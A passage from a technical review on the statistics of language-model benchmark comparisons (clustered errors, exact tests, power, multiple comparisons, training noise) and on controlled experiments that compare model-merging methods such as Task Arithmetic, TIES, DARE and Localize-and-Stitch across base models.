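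Repeated runs add nothing on multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities of the options, because scoring them involves no random choice of words. Miller advises against trying to make other tests work this way by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, so the variance of these chances across questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs cannot reduce it.

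### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in English will often fail it in German too. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this. With sᵢ for the score on question i and s̄ for the average score,

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

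where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If scores within a group tend to rise and fall together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

In results from Anthropic's models, the adjustment raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so its 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. The standard error tripled on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but rose by only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. M_MMLU also contains translations of the same questions, so its 60,000 questions give less precision than 60,000 independent ones would.

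For a paired comparison, the same formula applies to the differences between the models' scores. Grouping then matters only if one model's lead varies from group to group. For example, a merge that favours an expert trained in one language might gain on that language's version of every problem. Its lead would be similar across problems, so grouping by problem would change the error very little.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect with GSM-Symbolic, a test that generates many variants of each school word problem from a template. It scored a small mathematics model on many random sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.65 points when every problem in a set came from a different template, but 9.24 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates. The usual formula for independent questions gives almost the same standard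 error in both cases.

For groups of equal size m, grouping multiplies the variance by approximately 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. Qiu found ρ of about 0.74 for variants of a template, but only about 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified, whose coding tasks come from twelve software projects.

Even a clustered error is unreliable when there are few groups. With ten templates, intervals built by resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time instead of the intended 95%, because ten groups are too few to estimate how much groups differ. Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results on other questions and widens the ordinary interval accordingly, which brought coverage close to 95% for single-attempt scores.

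### When the normal approximation fails

The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which the distribution of scores approaches as the number of questions grows. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many tests are too small for this approximation. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time contained it only 92.5% of the time. Resampling the questions (the bootstrap) didn't solve the problem.

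The simulation drew true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100%, and the approximation is worst near the ends of that range, so it should work better for a coding score of 50% than for a refusal rate close to 100%. If a merged model refuses all 410 requests in HarmBench, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 99.1% to 100%. They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start by assuming that all accuracies are equally likely and update that assumption with the results. Their Bayesian methods also cover paired and grouped questions.

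For paired results, an exact version of McNemar's test calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly instead of using a normal approximation. On a small benchmark, the two methods can lead to different conclusions. Suppose that on HumanEval+ one merge alone solves 12 problems and another alone solves 4. The difference is 4.9 points and the half-width from the normal approximation is 4.7, so the result looks significant. But a fair coin tossed 16 times splits at least as unevenly as 12 to 4 in 7.7% of cases, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level under the exact test. The exact test is somewhat cautious because it can only produce certain p-values. A split of 13 to 3, a lead of 6.1 points, would be significant.

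Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that the methods give nearly the same answer on tests with thousands of questions, so their objection applies more to HumanEval+ than to GSM8K or MATH.

### Power

A non-significant result does not show that two methods are equally good, because the test may be too small to detect the difference. Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. If the true difference equals one half-width, the measured difference will fall below the half-width about half the time, so the power is only about 50%.

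Researchers often aim for 80%. Miller's formula for the number of questions then simplifies, for two similar models that answer each question once, to

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d/δ²

where δ is the true difference and 0.84 is the extra margin for 80% power. The next table assumes that exactly one model is right on 10% of the questions.

| Test | 95% half-width, paired | Difference detected with 80% power |
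|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| MBPP+ | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| HarmBench | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| IFEval | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| MATH | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Detecting a one-point difference would take about 7,850 questions, more than any of these tests has. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 independent questions in an example that uses next-token probabilities instead of right-or-wrong answers. He suggests that new tests include at least 1,000.

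Evaluators who can't add questions can detect smaller differences by running more attempts per question. In Miller's example of a test with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

### Comparing many methods

Merging studies usually compare more than two methods. The nine methods defined in the first section form 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce an average of 1.8 significant differences per benchmark.

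Chance can also produce a ranking that looks meaningful. Suppose nine merges are equally good and, for any two of them, exactly one is right on 10% of the questions. If their remaining errors are unrelated, the best and worst will typically be about 5 points apart on HumanEval+ and about 1 point apart on MATH. A new set of questions would put them in a new order, so a method could come first on one test and last on another even though all nine are equally good.

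Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false finding across all the comparisons to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one less, and so on. It stops at the first product above 0.05 and treats that comparison and all later ones as not significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. It suits a first search for promising methods, while Holm's suits a claim that one particular method is better.

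Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a free software library for such tests, applied Holm's correction to the MMLU scores of nine models in the Llama 3 report. MMLU has 14,042 questions, yet three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correcting for all 36 comparisons. These gaps were 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points, and by the unpaired formula each would have been significant without the correction. The tests were unpaired because Chandrahas had only overall scores, and question-level data might have made some of these gaps significant. But most benchmarks in merging studies are far smaller than MMLU, and differences of about a point are common in those studies too.

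The correction for multiple comparisons must count those that a paper leaves out. If researchers compare nine methods on ten benchmarks and discuss only the three most striking gaps, the correction still has to cover all 360 pairwise comparisons. Trying many values of λ and reporting only the best raises the same problem within a single method.

### Question noise and model noise

All these calculations treat the two models as fixed and estimate how much their scores would vary with other questions (question noise). Training the models again would also change their scores, even on the same questions (model noise).

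Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured model noise on 30 benchmarks with 465 language models of up to 32 billion parameters. To see how much chance matters in training, they trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten differing only in their random starting weights and ten only in the order of the training data. They also tested checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. The noise between the last checkpoints of a run correlated strongly with the noise from different starting weights and data orders, so they used checkpoints, which require no extra training, to estimate model noise.

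They found that some benchmarks have little question noise but a lot of noise between checkpoints. One is BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of scores across the last 30 checkpoints was 1.3% of the average score, while the best and worst of a group of models trained with similar compute differed by only 1.6%. A narrow confidence interval on BoolQ can therefore mislead, because the next checkpoint may score differently on the same questions. One possible reason is that small changes in training make a model more inclined to answer "yes", which would change many answers at once.

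Coding and mathematics tests had more noise between checkpoints, especially in small models. The figures are standard deviations as a percentage of the average score:

| Test | 1.5B model | 7B model | 13B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 13.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| MBPP+ | 23.5 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| GSM8K | 15.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| MATH | 25.0 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| BoolQ | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

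If a 7B model scores 60 on GSM8K, 5.3% of that score is 3.2 points, while the standard error from the questions is 1.3 points. Some of the variation between checkpoints may be real improvement, since the models were still training. Even so, model noise can apparently exceed question noise on a test of this size.

A benchmark with more questions is not necessarily less noisy. AutoBencher, a set of more than 30,000 questions written by a language model, had more noise between checkpoints than 300 questions from ARC Easy, a set of school science questions.

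Wang warns of the opposite mistake. Repeated training runs are all tested on the same questions, so the spread between their scores doesn't include noise from the choice of questions. Researchers who report only that spread will underestimate the uncertainty whenever that choice matters. A claim about a merging method needs to account for noise from both the training runs and the questions.

### Model noise in merging

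Heineman and colleagues studied models during their original training, and their figures may not carry over to merges of fine-tuned experts. Merging also has its own sources of model noise:

| Source | Methods affected | Way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | all | merge other sets of experts |
| Random seed used in training the experts | all | train the experts again |
| DARE's random mask | DARE | draw new masks |
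| Sample of data used in the merge | RegMean and other methods that need data | draw new samples |

The choice of experts is probably the most important source of variation. Rahamim and colleagues found that some experts retain their performance after merging much better than others, and a method that works well with one set may do badly with another. Retraining the experts takes a lot of compute, but drawing a new mask for DARE takes only another merge and evaluation. Weight averaging, Task Arithmetic and TIES involve no random step, so repeating them with the same experts and settings gives the same model.

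A significant paired test on a single set of experts shows that one merged model is better than another on that kind of question, but not that its merging method is better in general. To show that, researchers need to apply both methods to several sets of experts and compare them within each set. Suppose TIES beats Task Arithmetic by 2, −1, 3, 0 and 1 points on five separately chosen sets. The average lead is 1 point, and the standard deviation of the five differences is 1.6, which gives a standard error of 0.7. With only five values, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average instead of 1.96, so it runs from about −1 to 3 points, and TIES could be the worse method.

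Even this interval leaves out part of the question noise, because all five comparisons use the same questions. Sets that share experts would also be less informative than five separate ones, just as ten variants of one mathematics problem are less informative than ten different problems.

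## Controlled experiments on capability benchmarks

A fair comparison of merging methods uses the same experts and tests for every method and repeats the comparison on several base models. Two large experiments meet these conditions, but a different method did best in each. He et al. merged experts they had trained for the experiment, and Localize-and-Stitch had the highest average score. Hitit et al. merged public models that other people had fine-tuned for various purposes, and only Task Arithmetic reliably improved on the base model.

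### Five specialists on eight base models

He et al. used Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion. Each comes in a pretrained version and an instruction-tuned version, marked "it" or "Instruct", so there are eight base models. They trained five experts from each base model, one each for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety. They then merged the five experts with eight methods. They ran one of these methods, Localize-and-Stitch, both with training and in its dataless version, so each base model has nine results.

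Fisher Merging averages the experts' parameters, weighting each one by its estimated importance for that expert's task. Consensus TA runs Task Arithmetic and then undoes the changes to parameters that matter to fewer than two tasks.

The table gives normalised performance in percent, averaged over the five specialisms. The best result for each base model is in bold and the worst in italics.

| Method | Gemma-2-2b | Gemma-2-2b-it | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9b | Gemma-2-9b-it | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
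|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localize-and-Stitch | 76.8 | 90.4 | 74.6 | 96.1 | **92.7** | 100.1 | **91.7** | 95.1 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, dataless | 76.1 | 90.6 | 68.3 | 95.9 | 91.2 | 105.0 | 90.6 | **95.2** |
| Consensus TA | 74.7 | 90.5 | 75.5 | *91.6* | *87.2* | **106.5** | 83.5 | 91.1 |
| Task Arithmetic | 70.3 | 89.9 | 72.9 | 93.9 | 91.1 | 104.6 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| RegMean | **76.9** | **91.6** | **80.7** | 97.6 | 89.3 | *88.2* | 80.6 | 90.4 |
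| TIES | *61.7* | 87.0 | 63.0 | **98.6** | 92.1 | 101.1 | 81.4 | 93.7 |
| Weight averaging | 66.4 | 89.9 | *57.0* | 94.4 | 89.4 | 98.3 | 81.1 | 88.6 |
| DARE | 66.1 | *84.3* | 69.4 | 95.9 | 89.6 | 91.8 | *78.7* | 88.8 |
| Fisher | 68.4 | 88.8 | 61.8 | 92.1 | 89.4 | 98.1 | 80.3 | *85.4* |

RegMean, TIES and Consensus TA each come first on one base model and last on another. RegMean leads by 5 points on Llama-3.2-3B but trails the leader by 18 on Gemma-2-9b-it. TIES is first on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and last on Gemma-2-2b, where it trails RegMean by 15 points. Consensus TA is first on Gemma-2-9b-it and last on Gemma-2-9b, the pretrained version of the same model.

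How much instruction tuning changes the ranking varies by model. The rank correlation between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions is 0.90 for the small Gemma and 0.77 for the large Llama, but only 0.20 for the large Gemma and 0.11 for the small Llama. The average across all 28 pairs of base models is about 0.3, so a ranking obtained on one base model poorly predicts the ranking on another.

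Some of this is noise from the small tests. Suppose the coding and instruction-following experts both score 50. The confidence interval for an unpaired difference between two merges then has a half-width of 6.5 points on the average of the two coding tests and 6.0 on IFEval. Dividing by the experts' scores doubles these half-widths, and each specialism makes up a fifth of the average, so together they add about 3.5 points of uncertainty to normalised performance. Pairing could reduce this to as little as 1.6 points. The one-point lead of TIES over RegMean on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is within either margin. The gaps of 15 and 18 points are far outside both, so the reversals of TIES and RegMean are not just noise from the choice of test questions.

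### Is Localize-and-Stitch the best method?

Averaged over the eight base models, Localize-and-Stitch scores 89.7 and its dataless version 89.1. Subtracting the dataless score from the full version's score for each base model gives, in table order, 0.7, −0.2, 6.3, 0.2, 1.5, −4.9, 1.1 and −0.1 points. The mean difference is about 0.6 with a standard error of about 1.1. The 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to 3, so the results do not show that the training run helps.

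Localize-and-Stitch's lead over Task Arithmetic is also uncertain, averaging 2.5 points with an interval from −0.6 to 5.6. Its lead over the weakest methods is better supported. It beat DARE, Fisher Merging and weight averaging on all eight base models, by an average of about 6.6 points each. The interval for DARE is 3 to 10 points.

These intervals are probably too narrow, because the eight base models form four closely related pairs and He and colleagues trained and tested all the experts on the same data. Four of the six researchers had previously developed Localize-and-Stitch, which is a reason to look for confirmation from other groups. It doesn't invalidate the results, since the researchers published the experts and the evaluation code.

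A single model trained on the data for all five specialisms generally outperformed the merged models on those specialisms, but it lost more of the base model's other abilities.

### Base model size and retention

He et al. conclude that merging works better on stronger base models, meaning larger or instruction-tuned ones. They write that every method has higher normalised performance on the larger models in both families. But for instruction-tuned Llama, all nine of their results are lower at 8 billion parameters than at 3 billion. For example, DARE falls from 95.9 to 88.8 and TIES from 98.6 to 93.7.

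The larger models also differed in how they were trained. Their learning rate was five times as high, and their mathematics experts had an extra stage of reinforcement learning. The comparison with instruction-tuned models has a different weakness, because normalised performance includes what the base model could already do. An instruction-tuned model would therefore score higher even if merging transferred no more of the experts' skills.

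To see how merging affects other abilities, He and colleagues ran six more tests covering general knowledge, reading, question answering and translation, and divided each merged model's score by its base model's. The table compares this ratio, labelled retention here, with performance on the five specialisms, both averaged over the eight base models.

| Method | Five specialisms | Retention |
|---|---|---|
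| Localize-and-Stitch | 89.7 | 87.8 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, dataless | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| Consensus TA | 87.6 | 89.8 |
| Task Arithmetic | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| RegMean | 86.9 | 87.8 |
| TIES | 84.8 | 91.7 |
| Weight averaging | 83.1 | 91.0 |
| DARE | 83.1 | 87.1 |
| Fisher | 83.0 | 85.7 |

TIES and weight averaging rank in the lower half on the specialisms but retain the most. He and colleagues' explanation is that a small merging coefficient or a sparse change keeps the merged model close to the base. Task Arithmetic, which usually needs a larger coefficient than averaging to do well on the specialisms, retained less than averaging on six of the eight base models. On the other two, the large instruction-tuned models, it retained 6 to 7 points more, so distance from the base cannot be the whole explanation.

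In this experiment, merges of larger models typically kept more of their specialists' performance but lost more performance on other tasks. On the pretrained Gemma models, retention on those other tasks was between 91% and 100% at 2 billion parameters but between 60% and 82% at 9 billion. The higher learning rate may be responsible for the greater loss, because it moves the experts further from the base before merging.

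### Twelve public experts on four base models

Hitit and colleagues asked whether merging whatever fine-tuned models are available gives a better general model. They used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, and downloaded twelve fine-tuned versions, or experts, of each. From each set of twelve, they drew fifteen random subsets of two, four, six, eight and ten experts. They merged every subset with every method, and also merged all twelve. They scored each merged model by its average accuracy on sixteen multiple-choice tests.

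They also tested one method not described above, Subspace Boosting. It computes the singular values of a merged weight change and raises the weak ones to a common level, leaving the strongest unchanged. It can be applied after either Task Arithmetic or TIES. The table gives the average change from the base model in percentage points.

| Method | 2 experts | 6 experts | 12 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
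| Task Arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| Task Arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

The ranking depends on how many experts are merged. TIES narrowly ranks first with two experts, while Task Arithmetic with Subspace Boosting ranks last with two and first with twelve. The latter's results are also erratic in small merges. With four experts on Llama 3.1 8B, two thirds of its merges beat the base model, but the average change was −8.55, so a few merges must have failed badly.

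With twelve experts, the ranking of methods varies much less across base models than in the previous experiment. Task Arithmetic beats TIES, Model Stock, TSV-Merge and Iso-C on all four models. Iso-C is last on all but Qwen3 8B, where TSV-Merge is slightly worse.

### Do 100% of merges improve?

Hitit and colleagues report that 100% of Task Arithmetic merges of six or more experts (184 of 184) beat their base model, but these merges are not independent trials. Any two sets of ten drawn from the same twelve experts share at least eight members, and 83% on average. If the merges' scores are correlated to the same degree, the formula for grouped questions applies, with merges in place of questions, and fifteen such merges are equivalent to only 15/(1 + 14 × 0.83), or about 1.2, independent ones. For sets of six, which share half their members on average, the figure is about 1.9.

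All merges for a base model also answer the same questions and are compared with the same base score. If the base model scored low on those questions by chance, every merge would seem to improve on it.

A more cautious analysis counts each base model, with its own twelve experts, as one observation. When all twelve experts are merged, Task Arithmetic gains 0.89, 1.56, 0.88 and 0.74 points on the four base models, a mean of 1.02 with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 1.6. Its lead over TIES averages 0.89 points, with an interval from about 0.2 to 1.5. Both intervals exclude zero, so the main finding holds, but the gain is small and the evidence is limited to four observations from two model families.

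Hitit and colleagues write that Task Arithmetic also outperforms the best single expert on three of the four base models, but this claim is less secure. No expert can beat the best one, so the share of single experts that do should be zero. In their table, it is 17% for each Llama model, 67% for Qwen3 8B and 75% for Qwen3 4B. The reference scores therefore can't all be those of the best experts, and the comparison needs to be recalculated.

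### One large gain and a lower average

When Hitit and colleagues merged all twelve Llama 3.2 3B experts with Iso-C, the score on PROST, the physical reasoning test, rose by 13.07, while the average over all sixteen tests fell by 2.48 points. If the gain is in percentage points, as the other figures seem to be, scores on the other fifteen tests fell by an average of 3.5 points. Iso-C would have ranked first on physical reasoning alone but last on the overall average.

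The gain is also the largest of several hundred changes. Seven methods, four base models and sixteen tests give 448 changes at twelve experts alone, and the largest of so many will usually overstate the real effect. The gain may still be real, but because of this selection bias, new questions of the same kind would probably show a smaller one.

Task Arithmetic's average gain on Llama 3.2 3B could also come mostly from one test, since a 13-point gain on one test out of sixteen raises the average by 0.8 points, which is nearly the whole gain. Hitit and colleagues plot every test for every base model and report that Task Arithmetic's advantage comes from consistent gains across a wide range of tests, not from outliers. This addresses the concern, although it is based on reading the plots and not on a significance test for each benchmark.

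### Distance from the base model

Hitit and colleagues also measured how far each merge moved the weights from the base model, using the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes. This distance was generally below 50 for Task Arithmetic, TIES and Model Stock, with or without Subspace Boosting. For Iso-C and TSV-Merge, it was often between 100 and 300 on the two smaller base models and exceeded 300 on the two larger ones. The methods that moved the weights furthest also lost the most accuracy. Hitit and colleagues suggest that these merges leave the region of low loss around the base model and lose its knowledge.

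It is tempting to conclude that Iso-C's flattening of the singular values is harmful. But flattening cannot be what makes the distance so large. If a weight change has r singular values, its length is

√(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

and after Iso-C replaces each value with their mean σ̄, its length is σ̄√r, which is never greater. Strengths of 9, 2 and 1 give a length of 9.3, while three strengths of 4 give 6.9. Applied to the same weight change as Task Arithmetic, Iso-C would end up closer to the base model.

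The likelier cause is that the two methods start from updates of different lengths. Task Arithmetic in this study divides the sum of the task vectors by the number of experts, while the formula for Iso-C uses the sum itself. Suppose all task vectors have length ℓ and are orthogonal to one another. Hitit and colleagues found that they are roughly orthogonal. The sum of n task vectors then has length ℓ√n, and their average has length ℓ/√n. For twelve experts, these lengths are 3.5ℓ and 0.29ℓ, which differ by a factor of twelve. When Hitit and colleagues left the sum undivided in Task Arithmetic too, its accuracy fell rapidly as λ increased. The comparison between Task Arithmetic and Iso-C therefore partly reflects the difference in update length.

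The same formula helps explain why Task Arithmetic improves as experts are added. An average of two task vectors has length 0.71ℓ, and an average of twelve is shorter still, so the merged model is closer to the base. This undoes much of the damage to single experts, which scored 1.11 points below their base models on average. Returning to the base would only bring the change to zero, but Task Arithmetic reached +1.02. The experts must share some useful changes, which remain after averaging while unrelated ones shrink.

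### Why the two studies favour different methods

Plain weight averaging, which Hitit and colleagues call Task Arithmetic, has the best record in their study but ranks among the worst three of nine methods in the experiment by He and colleagues. The difference must come from the expert models, the tests or the settings.

He and colleagues merge experts that specialize in different tasks and test whether the merged model can still do each one. To score well, a merge has to keep much of what each expert changed in the base model. In the other study, the experts have no assigned tasks, and the tests measure general knowledge and reasoning, which the base model already has. Three quarters of those experts score below the base model. A merge that stays close to the base model therefore loses little, whereas one that applies every expert's changes in full also includes the changes that lowered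 their scores.

The two pools overlap. Five of the twelve experts for Llama 3.2 3B are the specialists that He and colleagues trained on its instruction-tuned version. The other seven include a smart-home assistant, a model that evaluates offers from the television programme *Shark Tank*, and one whose makers removed its tendency to refuse requests. The changes made to that last model conflict with those made to the safety specialist in the same pool. Methods designed to preserve each expert's distinctive changes will preserve both sets.

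The retention results of He and colleagues fit this explanation, since weight averaging came second of nine on general tests outside the five specialisms. The two studies therefore agree more than their main results suggest, because both are consistent with averaging preserving the base model's abilities but transferring specialist skills weakly.

Hitit and colleagues tested the role of overlap directly, but on a small scale. For both Qwen3 models, they merged three medical experts, three mathematics experts, and then all six together. On Qwen3 8B, the merge of six did about as well on each subject as the merge of that subject's three experts, with every method. On Qwen3 4B, Iso-C and Task Arithmetic with Subspace Boosting showed larger gaps between the two. Experts in clearly separate subjects can thus be merged together with little loss compared with merging each subject separately. The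 experiment mainly compares each method with itself, so it does not show which method is best for such experts.

The studies also differ in the number of experts, five compared with up to twelve, and in how the researchers chose the settings. Hitit and colleagues fixed one setting per method, whereas He and colleagues tuned most methods separately for each base model. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so it is uncertain how much each contributes to the disagreement.

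### Specialists in reasoning and tool use

*FusionEval* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison that tests specialists closer to current practice. They were trained in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. The mathematics, coding and science specialists learned from long written-out chains of reasoning, and the tool-use specialist learned to call outside software in the required format. The base models were the pretrained versions of Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B.

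Their methods include DELLA, which drops values at random, as DARE does, but drops small ones more often, and then resolves sign conflicts as TIES does. In the table, the first three columns of figures give normalised performance over eight benchmarks, and the last two give the raw score on the tool-use test. A dash means Cai and colleagues did not report the method for Llama.

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Tool use, 4B | Tool use, 8B |
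|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | 90.8 | 96.1 | 50.6 | 31.1 | 31.5 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, dataless | 89.4 | 97.7 | – | 31.5 | 39.1 |
| DARE | 89.0 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 30.6 | 31.8 |
| DELLA | 88.0 | 99.0 | 56.8 | 31.1 | 37.8 |
| TIES | 81.9 | 94.0 | 35.5 | 30.0 | 34.8 |
| Fisher | 72.9 | 67.7 | – | 45.1 | 29.8 |
| RegMean | 69.0 | 74.6 | – | 30.4 | 31.8 |
| Weight averaging | 66.3 | 77.8 | – | 33.8 | 34.1 |
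| Expert for the task | 100 | 100 | 100 | 66.0 | 67.5 |

The dataless version of Localize-and-Stitch ranks second on both Qwen models, which gives the method some of the independent support it needed. RegMean, which led on three small base models in the earlier experiment, does poorly on both Qwen models. Task Arithmetic ranks first on Qwen3 4B, but DELLA leads on the other two base models. The top four methods on Qwen3 4B are within 3 points of one another, and a quarter of the average comes from two mathematics competitions with 30 questions each. The order of these four methods could therefore easily change with new questions.

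With five experts, weight averaging is the same as Task Arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.2. Cai and colleagues used 0.3 for Task Arithmetic, which moved the merged model 50% farther from the base model and raised normalised performance on Qwen3 4B from 66.3 to 90.8. Moving farther from the base model can evidently raise scores on specialist tests as much as it lowers them on general tests.

The DARE result on Llama may show how large the model noise is. DARE dropped only a fifth of the values and used the same coefficient as Task Arithmetic, 0.3, so the two methods have the same expected weights. Yet DARE scored 6 points higher. Either random dropping helped, or a small random disturbance can shift the average by several points. On the Qwen models, DARE scored 2 points lower than Task Arithmetic, so it is doubtful that dropping helps in general. Repeating the merge with several random masks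 would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

He and colleagues also merged five specialists built on Llama 3.2 3B, so their results can be compared with those of the new experiment. TIES trails Task Arithmetic by 10 points in their experiment and by 15 in the new one. DARE trails Task Arithmetic by 3.5 points in theirs but leads it by 6 in the new one. Task Arithmetic itself retains 72.9% of the experts' performance in one experiment and 50.6% in the other. The same base model and merging method can therefore give very different results when the experts and tests change.

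Task Arithmetic has an average normalised performance of 90.8 on Qwen3 4B, even though the merged model loses almost all of the tool-use expert's advantage. On tool use, that expert scores 66.0, the other four experts score just under 30 without any tool-use training, and the merged model scores 31.1. Its normalised performance is therefore 47% of the expert's score, but it keeps only about 4% of the expert's lead over the other experts. The overall average is still high because the other seven benchmarks average 97.

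Formatting accounts for part of the failure. Cai and colleagues compared three Fisher merges on a question asking for the highest common factor of 36 and 24. All three identified the right function and numbers, but only one wrote the call in a form that the testing software could read. The other two failed, although one of them had worked out the correct answer, 12. Two examples cannot show how common the problem is, but they suggest that a merged model may identify the right function and numbers and still receive no credit.

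Cai and colleagues therefore also report each method's score on its worst benchmark, again relative to the expert, which changes the ranking considerably. On Qwen3 4B, Fisher Merging and weight averaging rank sixth and eighth by average score but first and second by worst score, with 54% and 51%. On Qwen3 8B, Fisher Merging has the lowest worst score of all the methods, 44%.

Further training can solve the problem. In one procedure, a new model writes its own answers and learns from the experts' word-by-word probabilities. It kept tool use at 66.1 on Qwen3 4B and scored 89.9 on average. However, the training took about ten hours on sixteen processors, while Task Arithmetic took less than a minute.

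### Merging two models at a time

*SimMerge* covers many more sets of experts. Researchers at Cohere and elsewhere took 85 specialised versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and merged 240 pairs of them with equal weights, trying averaging, SLERP and TIES on each pair. Averaging was best for 96 pairs, SLERP for 88 and TIES for 56.

These counts alone prove little about differences between the methods. If all three were equally good, chance would still make each the winner about a third of the time. The averages by task are more informative:

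| Task | Expert | Averaging | SLERP | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Mathematics | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Multilingual | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Retrieval and tool use | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

TIES is the best of the three methods in mathematics and the worst in code and multilingual tasks, where it scores 12 points out of 100 below averaging. In code, though, TIES ranks last with two or three merged models but narrowly first with four. In retrieval and tool use, the merged models lost 38% to 49% of the expert's score, depending on the method. One of the two tests for this task is a version of the tool-use benchmark that Cai and colleagues used, so their finding is not limited to Qwen and Llama.

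The best merging method for a pair of models is also partly predictable. A small network, trained on measures of similarity between the two models, picked the best method for new pairs in 68% to 88% of cases, depending on which method was best. The differences between methods are therefore not pure noise. However, the paper's formula for TIES compares the signs of the models' weights rather than those of their task vectors, so its results for TIES may not apply to the original method.

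### How far results on small models reach

Most of this evidence comes from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Several results suggest larger models lose less when merged. In three-way merges of the 7-billion-parameter models in *SimMerge*, the three fixed methods lost an average of 23% to 27% of the expert's score. In 100 three-way merges of a 111-billion-parameter model, the same methods lost 12% to 15%. In earlier experiments cited by He and colleagues, merging was also more effective on stronger base models. Those experiments used Google's PaLM 2 models, with up to 64 billion parameters.

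*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) measures the loss after merging experts from nine domains. With nine experts, the average loss falls from 0.739 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.430 for one with 32 billion. Larger models also needed fewer experts to come close to the lowest loss that merging could reach. This is better evidence than the fall in loss that merging is easier for larger models, because larger models have a lower loss before merging too.

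A larger model does not guarantee a better score on every benchmark, though. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, Task Arithmetic's average rose from 90.8% with Qwen3 4B to 96.1% with Qwen3 8B, but its score on tool use, its worst benchmark, fell from 47.2% to 46.6%.

There is little evidence about which merging method works best at large scale. At 111 billion parameters, SLERP lost 12.4%, TIES 13.9% and averaging 14.5%, but at 7 billion, averaging lost slightly less than SLERP. *SimMerge* did not test Localize-and-Stitch, RegMean or Consensus TA at either size. Those methods have been ranked only on models of at most 9 billion parameters, and even there the rankings vary between base models.

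## Experiments on tuning and test settings

Most merging methods have settings that the user chooses, such as the merging coefficient λ or the share of weight changes to keep. Changing these settings can alter a score as much as changing the method. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, merged a Japanese language model with two mathematics models, using DARE followed by TIES. The merged model solved 35.2% of 250 mathematics problems in Japanese with settings from a well-known tutorial, and 52.0% with settings from an automatic search. The gap is about twice the half-width of the 95% confidence interval for an unpaired difference on 250 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain it. A ranking of merging methods therefore applies only to the settings tested.

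### How many settings each method gets

He and colleagues tuned each method as its original paper prescribes, with a few exceptions, so the methods got very different numbers of tries:

| Method | Settings tried | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging, Fisher, Localize-and-Stitch | 0 | nothing |
| RegMean | 5 | weight of the off-diagonal entries in the XᵀX matrices |
| Localize-and-Stitch, dataless | 5 | share of values kept, from 10% to 50% |
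| Task Arithmetic | 10 | λ from 0.1 to 1 |
| TIES | 30 | three sparsity levels, ten values of λ |
| DARE | 30 | three sparsity levels, ten values of λ |
| Consensus TA | 35 | five sparsity levels for each of five tasks, then ten values of λ |

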